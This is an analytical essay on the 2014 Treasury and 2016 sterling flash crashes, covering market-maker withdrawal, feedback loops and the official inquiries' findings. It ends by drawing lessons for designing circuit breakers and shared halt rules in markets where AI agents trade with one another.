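Both events involved a feedback loop between price swings and the supply of orders in the order book. A market maker earns a small margin on each trade and hopes to sell what it has bought before the price moves. When the price swings, one badly timed purchase can lose more than hundreds of ordinary trades earn. The market maker can protect itself by widening its spread (the gap between its buying and selling prices), offering smaller quantities or withdrawing. Any of these leaves fewer orders near the current price, so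 the next order moves the price further. That larger move gives the remaining market makers a reason to pull back too.

A second feedback loop can form when a falling price triggers stop-loss orders and selling by trend-following programs. This selling pushes the price down further, and more sell orders arrive while the order book has fewer bids to fill them.

Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018), in *Flash Crash in an OTC Market*, set out three theories of why market makers leave. They may suspect that the people selling to them know something they don't. They may be unable to bear the risk of holding what they buy. Or they may base their prices on a related market, and not know what to quote when that market stops working.

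### Treasuries, 15 October 2014

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written by staff from five US agencies, reconstructs the day from trading records. At 8:30 in the morning, official figures showed that retail sales excluding cars had fallen 0.2 percent in a month. Economists had expected a 0.2 percent rise. The ten-year yield fell 11 basis points in 25 minutes, when a surprise of that size should have moved it by about 2, judging by the previous two years. Many investors had bet on rising interest rates and were already abandoning those bets, which may explain some of the overreaction. Over the next hour the order book became much thinner.

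The flash event started at 9:33, with no further news. The yield fell from 2.02 to 1.86 percent in just over six minutes and was back at 1.99 percent five minutes later. Trading volume was six to ten times its normal level. Market depth was about a fifth of its average for that time of day, so an order reached roughly five times as far into the book. Even so, trading never stopped, and the price did not skip levels as it moved.

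Bank-dealers and principal trading firms protected themselves in different ways. In the cash market, where traders exchange the bonds themselves rather than futures (contracts to trade them later), bank-dealers widened their spreads and for short periods made few or no offers to sell. Principal trading firms kept their spreads tight but offered much smaller quantities. They normally supply most of the orders near the current price, so their cuts account for most of the lost depth.

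| Ten-year cash market | Principal trading firms | Bank-dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volume, 9:33 to 9:39 (price rising, yield falling) | 73.5% | 21.4% |
| Share of volume, 9:39 to 9:45 (price falling, yield rising) | 62.3% | 33.6% |

As the price rose, some of the principal trading firms' algorithms kept offering bonds for sale, which probably helped to prevent gaps in the price. Others bought aggressively, and when the staff examined individual algorithms, they found that these purchases mostly increased the buyers' exposure. The buyers were therefore probably not market makers replacing bonds they had just sold. Bank-dealers also bought aggressively in the futures market, which increased their exposure.

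Despite all this trading, no type of firm significantly changed its net holdings of cash Treasuries during the twelve minutes, and the changes in futures were modest at most. The figures look more like firms trading back and forth with one another than like outside demand pushing up the price, since that demand should have left some group with many more bonds.

The turning point also suggests that traders were reacting to one another. Futures traders can see only the ten best prices on each side of the order book. At about 9:39, the price of 30-year futures had risen far enough to bring several large sell orders into view, and it began to fall at around the same time. Most of those orders never traded because the price did not reach them, so if they caused the reversal, it was because other traders saw them.

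The staff found no single cause. No trade was large enough to explain the move, and stop-loss orders played little part. Two futures purchases near the start, with face values of $300 million and $210 million, coincided with a further loss of market depth, but trades of that size were common on other days.

They could not say whether two other kinds of activity had affected the price:

- **Cancellations.** A few firms that hardly traded that day cancelled a very large number of futures orders far from the market price. The burst of messages slowed the exchange's computers, and some trading programs change their behaviour when they detect such delays.
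- **Self-trading.** Firms often traded with themselves, perhaps because one of a firm's programs accepted another's offer. This made up 14.9 percent of ten-year cash trading while the price was rising, compared with 5.6 percent on the comparison days. It also accounted for almost a fifth of the imbalance between purchases and sales that traders initiated in those six minutes.

The findings were preliminary, and the staff published only anonymous, aggregated data. Ten firms did 94 percent of the cash trading by principal trading firms, so a faulty program at one of them might not show up in the group total. The evidence makes a malfunction unlikely but does not rule it out.

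There is little later research on the event. In 2018 Schroeder and colleagues knew of no empirical study of the flash event in the market where firms trade Treasuries directly with one another, which they attributed to a lack of access to data. In *Retrospective*, Harkrader and Puglia (2020) examined a related market, mortgage-backed bonds, on the same day.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

A working group at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, conducted the main inquiry into the pound's fall. Its report, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), attributed the fall to a combination of factors and gave particular weight to the time of day, which was just after midnight in London and early morning in Asia. According to *Flash crash of the Pound*, Pound Sterling Live's summary of the inquiry, the bank staff on duty had less experience of trading sterling,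 lower risk limits and less knowledge of which algorithms suited the conditions.

The timings below are from that summary and from *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, an article by Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace of the Bank of England. These timings cover trading on the Reuters platform, which handles 5 to 10 percent of sterling-dollar spot trading (trading for immediate exchange).

| London time | What happened |
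|---|---|
| 00:06 to 00:07 | The book holds about £60 million of orders near the current price |
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Heavy selling takes the pound from $1.2600 to $1.2494 |
| 00:07:17 | Almost no orders to buy pounds remain |
| About 30 seconds later | Orders return, then thin out again |
| Shortly after 00:09 | Orders to buy pounds almost disappear again |
| About 00:09:30 | The book starts to refill |

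In the eight seconds of heavy selling, traders exchanged about £252 million on the platform. That was more than four times the value of all the orders near the price a minute earlier, so market makers must have been adding new offers to buy as sellers used up the old ones. Spreads hardly changed until 00:07:14. The market broke down only after the first 15 seconds, which *Anatomy of flash events* (Sinclair, 2019) also describes as orderly, with enough time for traders to see the fall and respond.

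The BIS group identified several sources of extra selling, including banks hedging their options. A bank that has sold clients the right to sell pounds at a fixed price loses more as the pound falls, and it can offset this by selling pounds itself. A falling price therefore leads to more selling. Stop-loss orders may have had the same effect. A news report released as the pound fell probably added little, because it contained no new information.

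These pressures contributed to an automatic pause on the futures exchange and used up the few remaining orders on the main spot platform. Market makers who relied on prices from those two venues then also withdrew. Trading became so disorderly that sources disagree about the pound's lowest price. The Independent put it at $1.15, while Pound Sterling Live reported $1.12 or $1.06, depending on the data provider.

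The inquiry did not rule out a trader's typing error or deliberate abuse, although it found little or no hard data to support either. According to The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?*, it did not discuss the conduct of individual banks or traders. The newspaper added that regulators had reportedly looked at the activity of a Citi trader in Japan, and that Citi said its trading operations had functioned appropriately. An individual mistake could therefore have started the fall, but it would not explain why so many others stopped buying.

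### How much the reactions added

Noss and colleagues tried to measure how much of the pound's fall the selling itself could explain. They used past exchange rate movements to estimate how far an imbalance between buying and selling normally moves the price. That estimate implies a fall of 1.03 to 2.87 percent for the sales they observed that night. The pound's initial fall of 1.8 percent, up to 00:07:15, is within that range, but the full fall of nearly 10 percent is three to ten times the estimate.

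If a feedback loop caused the whole difference, its gain was between about 0.7 and 0.9, using the formula *x*/(1 − *g*). This estimate is rough. The true gain would be higher because some of the observed sales were reactions to the falling price, but lower if other things also kept buyers away.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had data on a different part of the market, in which dealers trade currency derivatives directly with clients and with one another. Almost all of these are forwards, agreements to exchange currency later at a price fixed now. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (FCA, 2018) reports that dealers' trading fell from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million during the crash, and that the cost of buying and then selling rose to about 60 times its normal level.

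Dealers usually pass on the risk from client trades by trading with other dealers. They normally traded about £2.50 with one another for every £1 they traded with clients. During the crash this fell to 31 pence, so they could pass on less than a third of their client trades. Schroeder and colleagues see this as a likely reason why dealers left. The researchers found no evidence that dealers feared better-informed clients, but their estimate of how much information dealers' own trades carried is too imprecise to rule out zero.

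The FCA also reports that hedge funds and other firms stepped in, raising their share of trading from 35 to 98 percent. This overstates their help, because their share rose as a result of dealers almost ceasing to trade. The study's figures show that financial firms other than dealers made far more purchases per second than usual, but the total value they bought per second fell by two-thirds.

The FCA describes a loop between the spot and derivatives markets. Derivatives dealers take their prices from the spot market, so trouble there led them to withdraw. Spot traders then found it harder to hedge, which made the spot market worse. The FCA estimates that this loop made spot illiquidity 12 percent worse.

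By the same formula, a 12 percent increase corresponds to a gain of only about 0.11. Illiquidity and price are different quantities, but the small figure suggests this loop was a minor part of the crash. The evidence for the loop is also mixed. Schroeder and colleagues tested whether past liquidity in each market helped predict liquidity in the other, and they found an effect in only one direction, while a loop needs both. A second method, which traced the effects of a sudden shock, found effects in both directions.

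### People withdrew as well as machines

Both events fit the definition of an interaction failure, which is an incident that would not have happened if others had carried on as before. Based on the Bank of England estimate, the sales alone would probably have caused sterling to fall by only 1 to 3 percent. The US staff made no such estimate for Treasuries, so the evidence for interaction there is the lack of news, the thin order book and the small changes in holdings.

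It is less clear that the interaction was between machines. In the Treasury market, principal trading firms, which trade almost entirely by algorithm, kept their spreads tight. Bank-dealers, which trade by hand more often, widened theirs and sometimes stopped offering to sell. Some firms switched off their automated pricing and traded manually or by voice to reduce their risk. The sterling derivatives market that dealers left in 2016 was "still dominated by humans", according to Schroeder and colleagues.

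Algorithms were involved in both price swings. Some of those trading Treasuries traded in the direction the price was already moving, and Sinclair reports that the pound began to fall on several venues within microseconds, too fast for people to have carried the move from one to another. But neither inquiry isolated algorithms as the cause, which would have required a comparison with a similar market in which people made the decisions. Frazier therefore goes beyond the evidence in treating the pound's fall as confirmation that algorithms are prone to selling spirals.

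In *Keeping up with fast markets*, a speech for the Bank of England, Salmon (2017) points out that sharp price falls are much older than electronic trading, citing examples from 1637, 1929 and 1987. He considers the speed and the almost complete reversal new. A price far below an asset's value attracts buyers, which helps explain why recent flash events ended quickly and did little lasting damage.

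Salmon doubts that this will always happen. If a flash event coincided with the daily setting of a benchmark exchange rate, the false price could enter the recorded values of many other assets. The event could also coincide with a margin call, a demand that traders put up more money to cover possible losses. Either coincidence could force more sales after the original cause had gone.

### Circuit breakers for AI agents

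Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that AI able to do any task a person can do might first emerge from a network of less capable agents. They propose having these agents trade with one another in controlled markets, with rules designed to prevent runaway dynamics. A circuit breaker is an obvious rule for such a market, and automatic halts helped prevent crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation, but the sterling futures pause is a reason to be cautious about using them.

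The pause was meant to calm trading in futures, but some spot market makers used futures prices as a guide to their own. When futures trading paused, they lost that guide and had a reason to withdraw from the spot market, which was still open. Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017), in *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, write that the part of the fall they could not explain might support this account. In their shorter article, the Bank's staff say it is hard to know how much weight to give it. The falling price triggered the pause and also frightened market makers directly, so the effect of the pause is hard to separate from the effect of the fall itself.

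The Treasury swing reversed without a trading pause. The futures exchange had circuit breakers and the cash platforms had none, but trading was continuous on both. A market can therefore sometimes recover without a pause, but this does not show that pauses are harmful, since the pound's fall was much more severe.

Wang and Saxena's simulation could not have reproduced the sterling problem because its agents traded a single shareholding. A halt stopped all trading, and no second market depended on the price. AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate in many marketplaces would be more like the currency traders of 2016. If one marketplace paused, agents elsewhere might keep using its last price, which could be badly out of date, or stop trading for lack of a current price.

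Whether anyone could pause all the connected markets together depends on who controls them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations:

- **One organisation governs all the agents.** It can stop them all at once.
- **Several organisations share a set of rules.** They would have to agree in advance which systems stop together and who gives the order.
- **Agents meet on the open internet.** No central authority exists to stop them all.

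Sterling trading had no common switch either. The futures exchange could halt its own market, but the spot market stayed open.

Tomašev and colleagues would also separate the agents' market from the open internet and from real financial systems. Agents would get outside information through approved gateways, and people would check their transactions before they affected the real world. This could keep a crash among agents from spreading. But if many agents relied on one gateway for prices, its failure could leave them all without prices at the same time. Human checks would also slow the agents' offers, and in the sterling crash buy orders had almost disappeared within about 15 seconds.

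A circuit breaker for agents therefore needs a second rule for what agents outside the halted market should do when they lose its price. For example, they could widen their spreads and trade smaller amounts instead of leaving. A developer can test part of this rule on a single agent by cutting off its price feed and watching how it responds. To find out whether a thousand such agents would keep enough offers in the market, the developer has to run them together.
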